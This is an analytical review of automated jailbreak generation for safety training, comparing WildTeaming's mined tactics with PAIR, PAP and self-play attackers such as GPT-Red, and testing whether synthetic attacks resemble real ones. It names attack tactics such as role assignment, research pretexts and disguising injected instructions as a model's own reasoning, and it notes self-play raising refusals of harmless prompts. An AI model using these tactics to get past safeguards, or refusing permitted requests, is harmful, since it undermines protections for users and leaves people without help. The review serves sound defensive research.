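WildTeaming mined chat logs in the belief that attacks invented by language models rely on too few tactics. In its experiments, attacks composed from mined tactics succeeded about as often as those of PAIR, a leading rival method, and were more varied. But the two methods also search for attacks differently, which could explain much of the difference in variety. Later work on self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train against each other, shows that models can invent fairly varied attacks under the right conditions.

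### How models invent attacks

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a separate model judges each of the target's responses, and the attacker keeps revising its prompt until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. TAP (Tree of Attacks) extends PAIR and is so similar to it that WildTeaming left TAP out of its attack experiments to save computing time.

In PAP, a language model rewrites requests using a list of persuasion techniques that researchers compiled. In Rainbow Teaming, a model fills in a grid whose axes are attack style and risk category. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* objects that people had to define the styles by hand.

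"Invented by models" is a loose description, because researchers chose PAP's techniques and Rainbow Teaming's styles, and PAIR's instructions explicitly include one tactic, supplying an opening sentence for the answer. The attacker model's pre-training data may also have included jailbreaks from online forums. None of these methods extracts its tactics from user logs.

### Counting the tactics

The researchers ran their GPT-4 extraction on about 400 attacks each from PAIR, TAP and PAP, and compared the results with those from the chat logs. The last column below is the number of clusters divided by the number of prompts.

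| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Clusters | Clusters per prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 | 0.34 |
| "Do Anything Now" forum prompts | 666 | 6.57 | 510 | 0.77 |
| PAIR | 400 | 4.64 | 162 | 0.41 |
| TAP | 398 | 4.68 | 149 | 0.37 |
| PAP | 398 | 3.93 | 118 | 0.30 |

The logs yielded 35 times as many clusters as PAIR, but from 42 times as many prompts. PAIR has slightly more clusters per prompt, though that ratio favors smaller samples, as it did in the comparison between the logs and the forum prompts.

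A fair comparison would use samples of equal size. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large catch and a small one, and they solve it by working out how many species a smaller part of the large catch would contain. Here the calculation needs only *dₖ*, the number of log prompts that contain tactic *k*. In a random sample of *m* prompts out of *N*, the expected number of different tactics is approximately

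*S*(*m*) ≈ Σ [1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*dₖ*]

The term in brackets is the chance that tactic *k* appears in the sample at least once. The researchers could calculate this from their data, but the paper doesn't give the frequencies of most tactics. The published totals still imply that 400 log prompts would contain between 135 and about 1,600 clusters on average. The lower figure assumes that clusters grow in proportion to prompts, and the upper one that all tactics outside the 20 largest clusters are equally common. PAIR's 162 clusters fall within this range.

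The cluster counts from the two logs allow a rough estimate within this range. On average, one log has 8,427 prompts and about 3,200 clusters. Together they have 5,688 clusters, so doubling the number of prompts multiplied the clusters by about 1.77. If each halving of the prompts divided the clusters by the same factor, 400 prompts from the logs would yield about 260 clusters, 1.6 times as many as PAIR. The estimate could be well off, because the factor probably changes with sample size and combining two different logs adds more new tactics than doubling one would. The logs may be more varied than PAIR's attacks, but the difference is much smaller than 35 to 1.

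The number of tactics per prompt is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on sample size. Prompts from the logs averaged 6.26 tactics and PAIR's averaged 4.64, but the extraction method favored the logs. GPT-4 worked from a list of tactics that the researchers had found in those same logs, and it had to notice and define any other tactic itself. It therefore probably missed more of the tactics in the invented attacks. Repeating the extraction with a list drawn from PAIR and PAP attacks would show how much the list matters.

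The forum prompts average about as many tactics as the logs, which suggests that people who write jailbreaks tend to combine many tactics in both places, though copies of forum prompts may account for part of the logs' average. This is a reason to learn from human-written jailbreaks, but researchers can find those on forums without searching two million conversations. The 1,400 public jailbreak templates from TrustLLM are much simpler, with an average of only 3.24 tactics, fewer than PAIR's attacks.

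*WILDTEAMING at Scale* also treats the number of tactics per prompt as a sign of how adversarial an attack is. But PAIR's attacks used fewer tactics than the prompts in the logs and were about as successful as WildTeaming's.

### Comparing successful attacks

The researchers tested WildTeaming and PAIR on 159 HarmBench requests, with Mixtral as the attacker model for both. The table shows the ordinary success rate, which counts one selected attack per request, and the diversity measure *D*, which counts up to five distinct successes in 30 tries. The last two columns show how many tactic clusters the researchers found in the attacks. All the target models are from 2023.

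| Target | Success, WildTeaming | Success, PAIR | *D*, WildTeaming | *D*, PAIR | Clusters, WildTeaming | Clusters, PAIR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B | 93.1% | 94.3% | 88.1% | 59.5% | 55 | 27 |
| Tulu2-DPO-7B | 96.9% | 95.0% | 87.8% | 62.1% | 61 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.0% | 95.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 52 | 30 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 98.1% | 97.5% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 55 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.5% | 88.7% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 50 | 26 |
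| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 78.6% | 60.1% | 44.9% | 39 | 29 |

The success rates are nearly equal. Against GPT-4, the difference between 79.9% and 78.6% is two requests. The difference in *D* is much larger. WildTeaming scored 60.1% against GPT-4, or 478 distinct successes out of a possible 795, and PAIR scored 44.9%, or 357.

The gap in *D* against GPT-3.5 is 4.6 points. If the scores of individual requests have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so this gap could be due to chance. The gaps for the other five targets are at least three times the standard error.

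WildTeaming's attacks contained between 1.3 and 2.1 times as many tactic clusters as PAIR's. This is a fairer comparison than 5,688 against 162 because both methods worked on the same requests. It still favors WildTeaming somewhat, since a method with more successful attacks provides more text to search for tactics.

Cluster counts can also mislead because a single long template can contain many tactics, so a set of near-identical copies can have a high count. AutoDAN, another method in the comparison, starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and alters them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates prompts and keeps the most promising ones. Its *D* was about 20% on all four open models, which is what a method would score if it found one distinct attack for nearly every request and never a second. Yet its near-identical attacks contained 36 to 40 tactic clusters, more than PAIR's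 attacks did.

### Fresh starts and revisions

WildTeaming and PAIR differ both in where their tactics come from and in whether each attempt builds on the last. PAIR revises its previous attempt and aims for a single success, whereas WildTeaming draws new tactics for every attempt without using earlier results. *D* doesn't count a second success that resembles the first, so a method that starts afresh each time has an advantage on this metric, wherever its tactics come from.

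The similarity scores fit this explanation. The average similarity among the first five successes against GPT-4 on the same request was 0.802 for PAIR and 0.731 for WildTeaming. Among successes on all requests, it was 0.538 for PAIR and 0.530 for WildTeaming. PAIR's attacks therefore seem to repeat mainly within a request. However, this is weak evidence about tactics, because similarity between attacks on different requests depends largely on their topics.

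A simple check would be to restart PAIR from the plain request after each success and instruct it to try something different. If its *D* rose close to WildTeaming's, then WildTeaming's advantage would come mostly from the fresh starts.

In the main experiment, every WildTeaming attack combined three random mined tactics with a supplied opening sentence, the tactic named in PAIR's instructions. The researchers added the opening sentence to keep the comparison with PAIR fair. Because it could also have contributed to the advantage, they measured its effect using Vicuna-7B and HarmBench's 41 validation requests.

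This tactic's advantage over a random mined tactic is probably smaller than it first appears. The paper gives a *D* of 78.5% for "1 (fix seed leading sent.)" and 65.4% for "1 (random)", but the number in the first label seems to leave out the fixed tactic, because the main setting, described as the fixed tactic plus three others, is labeled 3. If so, the attacks that scored 78.5% contained two tactics and should be compared with the 74.6% for two random ones. The table below assumes this reading and matches the settings by their total number of tactics.

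| Total tactics | Supplied opening plus random tactics | Random tactics only |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 78.5% | 74.6% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 77.1% |
| 4 | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| 6 | 86.3% | 79.0% |

The supplied opening raised *D* in all five rows, by an average of 5.6 points. No single difference is convincing with only 41 requests, but five in the same direction suggest a real effect. It shows the value of choosing a tactic already known to work, rather than an advantage for invented tactics. People wrote this tactic into PAIR's instructions, and WildTeaming also found it in the chat logs.

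WildTeaming beats PAIR even without the supplied opening. Attacks using four random mined tactics scored 80.5%, with 165 distinct successes, while PAIR scored 56.1%, with 115. Attacks using one random mined tactic scored 65.4%, but that lead over PAIR is small enough to be chance. WildTeaming's attacks still started fresh on every attempt, so the result can't separate the value of mined tactics from the value of drawing tactics at random.

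The experiment also shows that measures of variety can move in opposite directions. With two tactics per attack, including the supplied opening raised *D* from 74.6% to 78.5% but cut the number of tactic clusters in the attacks from 32 to 21. A developer who chose settings by *D* alone could end up with fewer tactics in the training set.

### Testing the origin of tactics directly

To test whether mined tactics are better, researchers would have to change only the source of the tactics. They could build one pool from chat logs and another by asking a language model to propose tactics without seeing any logs. A third could come from PAIR, TAP and PAP attacks. WildTeaming found at most 429 clusters in these, so pools of about 150 tactics each would be practical. Each tactic would need a name and a definition in the same format, because a clearer description might produce a better attack.

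The same attacker model would then rewrite the same requests, using the same number of tactics from each pool and the same filters. The test also needs a control in which the attacker model disguises the requests without a list of tactics. WildTeaming's instructions allow the attacker model to add its own tactics, so without the control nobody could tell how much of the result came from the pool.

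Clustering the pools of mined and model-generated tactics together would show how much they overlap. A model trained on jailbreaks posted online may reproduce many of the tactics that users wrote. If most tactics appeared in every pool, mining would be useful mainly for the few that models don't generate.

The researchers would fine-tune identical models on equal numbers of attacks from each pool, with the same refusals. They would also need harmless prompts written with the same tactics, since those made a large difference in the 2024 experiments. A mixed pool would be worth including because mined and invented tactics may cover different weaknesses.

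The test attacks should not favor any pool of tactics. Good sources would be jailbreaks that users wrote after the mined logs ended and an attacker that adapts to each model. Detecting a fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 20% to 15%, at a 5% significance level and 80% power, would take about 900 attacks per model if each model gets different attacks, and fewer if all models get the same ones. The researchers would also need several training runs per pool, because otherwise they could mistake random differences between runs for an effect of the tactics.

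### Self-play from WildJailbreak prompts

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* comes close to this test. Its method, Self-RedTeam, trains one model to play both attacker and defender. Training uses 26,000 vanilla queries from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half benign. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. The attacker's instructions describe the goal but list no tactics, so the model invents its own attacks. The study uses WildJailbreak's adversarial queries, which contain the mined tactics, only for evaluation.

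A classifier judges each exchange. The attacker earns a reward if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, and the defender earns one for avoiding both. The attacker also earns a reward for not changing whether a request is harmful. As the defender improves, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find others.

The researchers support the method with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. The attacker *A* writes a prompt *x*, the defender *D* gives a response *y*, and a reward model assigns a score *r*(*x*, *y*), which is −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one:

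min over *A*, max over *D*, of E[*r*(*x*, *y*)]

According to the theorem, the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. If the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1. The defender could raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the original pair would not be an equilibrium.

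The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the reward model. It also assumes an attacker that can switch to any prompt that works. A real attacker model tries only the kinds of prompt it tends to write, so the defender isn't trained against the rest. Mined tactics could help to supply the missing kinds.

The researchers compared self-play with training a defender on fixed prompts, apparently the same vanilla queries without the attacker's rewrites. They also trained both versions on ordinary answers to preserve their general usefulness. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak's harmful test attacks, which use mined tactics, and on "Do Anything Now" prompts.

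| Model | WildJailbreak: untrained | Fixed prompts | Self-play | "Do Anything Now": untrained | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 51.7% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
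| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 93.7% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

Compared with fixed prompts, self-play lowered the ASR on the mined-tactic attacks for all five models, by 4.5 to 19.2 points. Training against invented attacks therefore gives some protection against mined tactics. On "Do Anything Now", self-play made almost no difference for four of the models and helped only the fifth, which started without safety training. In versions trained without the ordinary answers, self-play helped the three Qwen models on "Do Anything Now" by 5.9 to 8.2 points but made Llama 3.1 8B 4.9 points worse.

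The test results may differ because language models wrote both the self-play attacks and the WildJailbreak attacks, while people wrote the forum prompts. The defender may have learned partly to resist the style these model-written attacks share. Self-play also made models slightly more likely to refuse WildJailbreak's harmless test prompts. For the model with its safety training removed, these refusals rose from 10.6% to 19.4%, so some of its gain probably came from refusing more in general.

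After self-play, between 21% and 54% of the mined-tactic attacks still worked. Attacks of this type worked 1.7% of the time on WildTeaming's own model, but that model had trained on the same tactics, and the two studies used different base models. To measure the difference properly, the researchers would have to train another defender on WildJailbreak's adversarial queries and keep the rest of the setup the same. The dataset has more than enough queries for this.

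### How varied are invented attacks?

Self-RedTeam also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks by WildTeaming's seed tactics, 86.3% fell under a single tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

They summarise the spread as an effective number of tactics, which rose from 1.9 to 4.6. The usual formula, which fits their figures, is

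*N*eff = exp(−Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*)

where *pₖ* is the share of attacks that use tactic *k*. Ten equally common tactics would give 10, and a single tactic would give 1. The shares of the 15 most common tactics in the chat logs give about 12, even if everything else counts as one tactic. On this measure users are more varied than the self-play attacker. The comparison is rough, because the log figures count several tactics per prompt and the list came from the logs. GPT-4o had no category for a tactic that users had never tried.

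OpenAI has tried self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker is mainly meant for prompt injection, which involves planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads or trying to override the developer's instructions. Its training also covers jailbreaks, but nearly all the published results concern prompt injection, so they apply to jailbreaks only by analogy.

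Wallace and colleagues also found that invented attacks can become repetitive. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but training against many defenders with different weaknesses made it more varied. Both studies therefore suggest that WildTeaming's concern about a narrow range of tactics was justified, but that the training setup causes much of the problem.

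Self-play also produced better defenders than a fixed attacker did. In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against prompted attackers and against an attacker that was also learning. The model became robust fastest, and ended up most robust, when trained against the learning attacker. This result challenges PAIR and WildTeaming, which both use fixed attacker models.

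There is some evidence that the protection extends to attacks written by people. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every human-written attack in a dataset from a 2025 prompt injection competition. One attack appeared to succeed, but that was a grading error. However, people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it. OpenAI also changed much else between models, and the result includes no comparison with a model trained on mined attacks.

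### The best case for invented attacks

The clearest advantage of using models to invent tactics is that they can find new ones, since logs contain only what someone has already tried. Late in its training, GPT-Red began disguising its instructions as the target model's own reasoning. According to Wallace and colleagues, this tactic was new when they found it, although another group discovered it around the same time. The chatbots in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat did not write out their reasoning before answering, so their users had little reason to try it.

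Novelty is hard to measure, though. The Self-RedTeam paper treats higher perplexity, which means a text is more surprising to a language model, as evidence of new strategies. It reports a perplexity of 24.74 for self-play attacks, compared with 8.62 for attacks from a model trained against a fixed defender. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* instead treats low perplexity as a sign of natural writing. Unusual wording can raise perplexity without any new tactic, so someone would have to read the attacks to know whether their tactics are new.

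Invented attacks can also cover harms that rarely appear in logs, such as biological and chemical weapons, because a developer can ask a model for attacks on any subject. This is a strong argument against training on whole prompts from logs, but a weaker one against mining tactics, because WildTeaming can apply mined tactics to any request. Mining still misses tactics that suit only a rare subject, such as a pretext that would work only in a conversation about laboratory work.

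Models can also invent tactics without user data. Jailbreak logs can contain private or embarrassing material even when users have agreed to publication, and a new developer may have no logs. The resources required for invention vary widely. GPT-Red took the resources of a leading company, while a typical Self-RedTeam experiment ran for two to four hours on four high-end processors.

Wallace and colleagues argue more generally that datasets of attacks collected from human testers, prompted models and real-world use are too small, so a model can learn the particular patterns in them and remain vulnerable to an attacker that adapts. Combining tactics partly addresses this, because a few hundred tactics allow billions of combinations. But it doesn't add new tactics, which a trained attacker can look for.

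This argument has limits. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human testers in the competition's scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that it would not generate. Their jailbreak training also rejects attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations, so it depends on some idea of what users write.

Other researchers use real jailbreaks as a guide for inventing new ones. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, look for differences between real jailbreaks and safety training data, then generate new prompts to fill the gap. They report much lower attack success rates on Qwen and Llama models without a loss of usefulness. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) instead has a single model attack itself, on the grounds that this exposes weaknesses specific to that model.

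Developers could also combine mining with self-play. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red readily follows examples and general strategic guidance, so a developer could give a similar attacker a few mined tactics at a time and reward it for finding versions that still work. The defender would then practice against tactics the attacker might never have tried unprompted.

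## Whether the synthetic attacks resemble real ones

WildTeaming's attacks use tactics that real users tried, but they differ from real jailbreaks in most other respects. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* acknowledges in its ethics statement that the attacks "do not fully resemble in-the-wild user queries by forms and content". It suggests that the attacks may have taken on the style of the models that wrote them and the biases of the filters. The paper doesn't measure the difference. Other studies, mostly of classifiers that screen prompts, suggest that the difference matters, because a classifier trained on one kind of prompt often does much worse on another.

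### Five parts of a real attack

Real attacks vary in what people ask for, which tactics they combine, how they word the prompt, how many messages they send, and when they send them. Mining chat logs affects only the tactics in the synthetic attacks, and even those match real attacks loosely.

| Part | Real attackers | WildJailbreak's harmful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Whatever the person wants | GPT-4's requests, in 13 reported categories of harm |
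| Tactics | The person's own choice, or a template's | Two to seven at random from 500 mined clusters |
| Wording | The person's own, or a template's | Mixtral's or GPT-4's |
| Turns | One or many | One |
| Date | Any, including the present | Tactics from April 2023 to May 2024 |

Most of the flagged messages in both logs were sexual, whereas sexual content is just one of the 13 harm categories the paper reports for WildJailbreak. GPT-4 also phrases requests in ways that people probably wouldn't. One published example asks for guidance on "illicit smuggling techniques" for narcotics, and another asks for ways to exploit vulnerable people during a mental health crisis. A real smuggler has little reason to call the techniques illicit. If GPT-4 often labels the harm like this, a model trained on its requests could learn to rely on the label, which most real users would leave out.

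The synthetic attacks use tactics taken from real users, but not in the same proportions. "Specific detailed instructions", the largest cluster in the pool, may appear in as many as 37% of the mined prompts. If the program draws an average of 4.5 tactics per attack and gives all 500 clusters equal chances, it selects this tactic for only 0.9% of attacks. The attacker model probably writes detailed instructions into many other attacks, so the tactic's frequency in the finished text may be closer to its frequency in the logs.

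Random sampling also removes any pattern in how people combine tactics, so any two tactics appear together about as often as chance predicts (a lift close to 1). The program also picks tactics without regard to the request, so it is as likely to supply a sexual character for a request about fraud as for one about explicit text, although the attacker model can skip a tactic that doesn't fit.

A developer who knew the real proportions could correct the synthetic ones by giving some attacks more weight in training. If a kind of attack makes up a share *p* of real attacks and a share *q* of synthetic ones, its weight would be

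*w* = *p* / *q*

An attack type that makes up 30% of real attacks and 10% of synthetic ones would get a weight of 3. Weighting can't help when an attack type is missing from the synthetic data (*q* = 0), and only new data can fill that gap. WildJailbreak has no attacks spread over several messages, and it has no tactics that users invented after the logs ended, unless the attacker model happened to add one.

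### Stock phrases and variety

The phrase "you are a" occurs 15,371 times in WildJailbreak's 82,728 harmful attacks, even though the researchers had removed some of the attacks that began with it. "Working on a" occurs 8,475 times, "remember this is" 7,272 times and "a world where" 6,485 times. These phrases probably come from a few common devices, such as assigning a role, using a project as a pretext, and inventing a setting.

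People use such phrases too, and many popular jailbreak templates assign the model a role. The synthetic attacks are clearly repetitive, but *WILDTEAMING at Scale* gives no matching counts for the mined prompts, so the counts don't show whether real jailbreaks are less repetitive.

The paper also measures variety by dividing the number of different three-word sequences in a text by the total number. The harmful attacks score 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the vanilla harmful queries. Rewriting may have made the prompts more alike, but the difference could also come from the amount of text. The attacks are longer and more numerous than the vanilla queries, and the score tends to fall as text grows because common sequences recur.

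Two other measures in the paper give mixed results. Entropy, which is high when many different sequences occur at similar rates, is 20.00 for the attacks and 17.40 for the vanilla queries. If the unit is bits, the attacks are as varied as a text with about 1,050,000 equally common sequences, and the vanilla queries are as varied as one with about 173,000. But entropy tends to rise with the amount of text, so it has the opposite bias.

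The remaining measure, the mean segmental type-token ratio, is usually the average share of distinct words in segments of equal length. The vanilla queries score 0.81 and the attacks 0.75. Length distorts this measure less, but a segment may contain several short queries on different subjects or only part of one long attack, which naturally repeats the words of its topic. The attacks are probably somewhat more repetitive than the vanilla queries, but the evidence is weak.

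None of these figures compares synthetic text with real text, because GPT-4 also wrote the vanilla queries. Variety also doesn't establish resemblance, since real jailbreaks can be extremely repetitive. Zhao and colleagues found one prompt 3,903 times in WildChat. A better comparison would use equal amounts of text from the synthetic attacks and the 16,854 mined prompts, first with duplicates and then without them.

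### Three tests of resemblance

Researchers could train a classifier to tell synthetic attacks from real ones, compare how often each tactic appears in the two sets, or train a model on synthetic attacks and test it on real ones, though each method can miss something important.

For the classifier test, they would mix equal numbers of real and synthetic attacks, train the classifier on some and test it on the rest. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. A higher accuracy *a* sets a minimum for the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of prompts:

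*TV* ≥ 2*a* − 1

If a classifier could tell synthetic attacks from real ones with 90% accuracy, the distance between the two distributions would be at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the classifier might rely on punctuation or spelling, which may have no effect on whether an attack works. An accuracy near 50% could just mean that the classifier is too weak to find the differences.

A classifier can easily reach high accuracy at separating synthetic attacks from real ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. The datasets contained attacks and ordinary prompts, and one of them was WildJailbreak. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. Datasets differ in topic, format and length, so a classifier could probably separate two collections of real jailbreaks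 too. Researchers would need to measure how accurately it separates the jailbreaks in LMSYS-Chat-1M from those in WildChat, and treat only accuracy above that level as evidence that the synthetic attacks are unrealistic.

To compare tactics, researchers would run the same extraction on both sets of attacks. If tactic *k* makes up a share *pₖ* of the mentions in real attacks and *qₖ* in synthetic ones, the distance is

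*TV* = ½ Σ |*pₖ* − *qₖ*|

WildTeaming's published figures give a rough minimum for the distance between the mix of tactics in the logs and the mix that the program supplied. The 20 largest clusters seem to account for about 26% of mentions in the logs, but equal sampling from 500 clusters would give them 4%. The program never supplies tactics from the 5,188 clusters that WildJailbreak leaves out, which have at least one mention each and so make up at least 4.9% of the total. Together these gaps make the distance at least 0.27, though merging near-duplicate clusters could reduce it.

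This test does not account for requests, wording or turns. Errors in the extraction also affect its results, and two sets of attacks could have the same tactic frequencies but combine the tactics differently.

Training a model on synthetic attacks and testing it on real ones comes closest to measuring what a developer needs to know. The researchers would also have to train a second model on the same number of real attacks, because a poor result could otherwise mean only that the test was hard. Even then, the result would depend on which real attacks were in the test.

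WildTeaming's best evidence on whether its synthetic attacks resemble real ones is its test on "Do Anything Now" templates, where training on WildJailbreak cut the attack success rate to 14.0%. People wrote the templates, but the researchers filled them with HarmBench requests, so only part of each attack was real.

### Classifiers and real prompts

Studies of moderation classifiers have compared real and synthetic prompts more directly. These classifiers only label a prompt as harmful or harmless, so the results apply to chat models by analogy.

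In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that visitors had sent to an online demonstration of Vicuna in March and April 2023. They used only the first message of each conversation. Four researchers labeled the prompts with help from automatic tools and classed 7.10% as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaks.

The team then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on half of these prompts and tested it on the other half. For comparison, they trained the same model on six older toxicity datasets. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic prompts that the model flags):

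F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model trained on the six older datasets together had an F1 of 42.7% and flagged 5.1% of the jailbreaks. With real prompts, the F1 was 72.1% and the model flagged 83.5% of the jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation tool, which WildTeaming later used to select prompts for mining, flagged 10.5%.

ToxiGen, one of the older datasets, consists of machine-generated text. A model trained only on it flagged 80.0% of the jailbreaks, nearly as many as the model trained on real prompts. But its precision was 20.4%, so about four out of five prompts it flagged were harmless.

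ToxicChat is good evidence that older toxicity data, much of it from social media, was a poor substitute for chatbot prompts. It doesn't show that synthetic jailbreaks are a poor substitute, because none of the six datasets was a collection of jailbreaks. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 86 jailbreaks. If the same popular templates appeared in both the training and test halves of the data, the model trained on real prompts had an advantage that it would lose against new templates.

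Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) came closer to a direct comparison in *WildGuard*. They trained WildGuard, a classifier from Ai2, on 86,759 items from several sources, then retrained it with one source removed at a time. The table gives its F1 for identifying harmful prompts. The item counts are sums of figures in the paper and leave out 3,501 items that the team added to cover difficult kinds of response.

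| Source removed | Items | Average F1 on five public tests | F1 on WildGuard's synthetic attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| Synthetic adversarial | 40,356 | 84.6% | 77.1% |
| Synthetic vanilla | 31,523 | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| Prompts from chat logs | 1,888 | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| Annotator-written | 9,491 | 84.8% | 84.5% |

WildTeaming produced the synthetic adversarial prompts, which make up nearly half of the training data. Removing them lowered F1 by 8.4 points on similar test prompts, but lowered the average F1 on the five public tests by only 1.5 points. Removing the logged prompts, which make up about 2% of the data, lowered that average by 2.2 points. Nearly all of that loss was on ToxicChat, where F1 fell by 10.3 points.

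Each kind of data therefore helped most on prompts of its own kind, and the large synthetic set did not make up for the loss of a small real one. However, the comparison favors the logged prompts. Some of them came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which apparently drew on the same website as ToxicChat during an overlapping period, so the two may share some prompts. Also, only about a quarter of ToxicChat's toxic prompts are jailbreaks, so much of the gain may have come from undisguised requests.

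Scores for other classifiers also suggest that synthetic tests imperfectly predict performance on real prompts. The permissive version of Aegis-Guard, another open classifier, had an F1 of 62.9% on WildGuard's synthetic attacks, compared with WildGuard's 85.5%. On the real prompts in ToxicChat, it scored slightly higher than WildGuard, with 73.0% against 70.8%. Still, mostly the same classifiers scored poorly on both tests.

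In their main practical test of WildGuard, Rao and colleagues used it to screen prompts and answers for a small chat model, and the success rate of WildJailbreak's test attacks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. This result may not carry over to real attacks, because WildTeaming produced both the test attacks and much of WildGuard's training data. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may not match natural prompts, and that they had too few logged prompts to cover every situation.

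### Unfamiliar prompts in recent tests

Newer classifiers have the same difficulty with prompts from unfamiliar sources. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. Fomin measured their AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested each dataset on a classifier trained without it.

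With WildJailbreak held out in this way, accuracy was 78.6%. Since 91% of its prompts were malicious, flagging every prompt would have been more accurate. WildTeaming's attacks therefore seem to differ from those in the other datasets, though most of those datasets aren't samples of real jailbreaks either. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models, which screen a chat model's prompts or answers, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones.

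Part of this drop comes from the mix of prompts. Harmless prompts made up 500 or 600 of the public ones (the paper's counts disagree) but only 10 of the new ones, so a model that rarely flags anything harmless had an advantage on the public set. Even if Qwen3Guard judged every harmless public prompt correctly and every harmless new one incorrectly, it would have caught at least 83% of the harmful public prompts but only 36% of the harmful new ones. Its detection rate therefore fell by at least 47 points.

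Young suspects that the guard models had seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, since more than half of them presented a harmful request as research or business. Young created these prompts for the study rather than sampling real attacks, so the results only show how the models handle unfamiliar attacks. The drop also varied by model, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points.

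Some evidence suggests that the form of the training prompts matters less when a guard model learns to reason. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to generate reasoning about prompts from two datasets, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each. WildGuardMix, WildGuard's dataset, has many jailbreaks, while the prompts in AEGIS 2.0 are simpler. The two guard models performed about equally. If this holds more widely, developers could worry less about making synthetic attacks realistic. But the experiment compared simple prompts with adversarial ones, rather than synthetic attacks with human ones.

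After release, a developer can also watch for prompts that differ from the usual ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for changes in a classifier's scores. When the researchers introduced real jailbreaks at a known point, the monitor detected the change in 10 of 10 trials with Llama Guard and 7 of 10 with a smaller classifier, DeBERTa. It was less useful against attacks designed to fool DeBERTa, because that classifier scored them at about 0.01, much like safe prompts. Llama Guard scored the same attacks at 0.78 on average, compared with its usual 0.05, so a second classifier can reveal attacks that fool the first.

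### How complex real jailbreaks are

WildTeaming's attacks could also be more elaborate than real ones. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, the largest study of how complex real jailbreaks are, found that they differed little in complexity from ordinary conversations. The researchers analyzed 103,981 of the 2.2 million conversations they had pooled from sources including LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat, ShareGPT (where people posted their ChatGPT conversations), and two red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON.

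They used 12 measures of the users' messages, including length, variety of words, readability, predictability and how well the text could be compressed. They compared normal conversations with successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks using Cliff's delta. For values *X* and *Y* drawn at random from two groups, it is

*δ* = *P*(*X* > *Y*) − *P*(*X* < *Y*)

The effect size, delta, ranges from −1 to 1, and the researchers treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Only 3 of 36 comparisons showed a larger difference, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20. If there were no ties, a user message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation 60% of the time.

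The researchers conclude that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks become. However, they identified jailbreaks by toxic text, regardless of the user's intent. This method would classify a politely worded request for malware as normal and an insult that drew an insulting reply as a jailbreak.

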